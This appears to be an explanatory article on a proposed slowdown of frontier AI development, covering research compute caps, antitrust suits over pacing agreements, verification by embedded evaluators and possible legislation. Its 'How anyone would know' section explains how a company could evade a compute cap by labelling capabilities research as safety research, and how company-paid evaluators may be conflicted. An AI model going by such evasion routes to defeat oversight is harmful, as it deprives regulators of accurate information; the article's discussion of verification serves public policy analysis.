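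The plan to reallocate computing power could make a slowdown profitable. A company that moves most of its chips from research to serving customers will have more to sell and will spend less on staying ahead, as long as its rivals do the same. But a start-up with no customers may use nearly all its computing power for research, so a 15% cap on research use could ruin it. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small developers, as the three state laws do for most duties, though they would then have to watch for small companies with dangerous models.

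Amodei stands to gain from a slowdown, but he could still be right about the danger. His company has also accepted that customers will wait longer for its next model and that competitors could use the time to catch up. The objection about self-interest is strongest against letting the leading companies choose the pace among themselves. It is weaker against a law that elected officials write and a regulator enforces, which Amodei also wants, although companies would lobby over the details.

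### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its guide *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI research as a violation of this rule. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They based their case on public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need an antitrust exemption and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies can argue that their executives' praise for the same idea does not amount to an agreement.

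AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work without an exemption than the debate suggests. The 1984 law that protected American computer companies when they joined forces to compete with Japan still limits the damages that partners in joint research can owe. Its protection is only partial, because an agreement to do less research does not count as joint research.

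Antitrust law mainly obstructs private deals between the leading developers, which are the deals critics have most reason to distrust. It would not stop a company from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, or Congress from ordering every developer to slow down.

### How anyone would know

A government can estimate how many chips a company has, but it cannot see from outside what the chips are used for. A company could label capabilities research as safety research, and some research is both. If a company kept to a 15% cap on paper but used another 10% of its computing power for restricted research labeled as safety research, it would exceed the cap by two thirds.

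Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far. They can read a company's internal plans, talk to its researchers and see which experiments it is running. Amodei compares them to the officials that bank supervisors place inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has announced that it will admit what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form" of them.

Supervisors inside a bank work for the government, while an AI company chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for such work. An evaluator that wants to keep a contract worth $200 million a year has a reason not to upset its client. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now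 works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but those auditors answer to regulators and courts. A law could make AI evaluators answerable in the same way, or have a public body pay them.

The American and Chinese governments would find it easier to exchange verified totals of chips and electricity than to let in each other's evaluators, but they would learn less from the totals.

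### What Congress might do

Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply. Congress may be more willing to pass one after the new Democratic majorities take their seats in January 2027. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties used the midterm elections to oppose unlimited growth in data centres. Many objected to noise and pollution rather than superintelligence, but local opposition could still slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power.

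Trump responded by urging communities to make the companies pay and let them build. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He can veto a bill that limits the pace of AI, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Until a law passes, Anthropic can start its delayed training run whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough.
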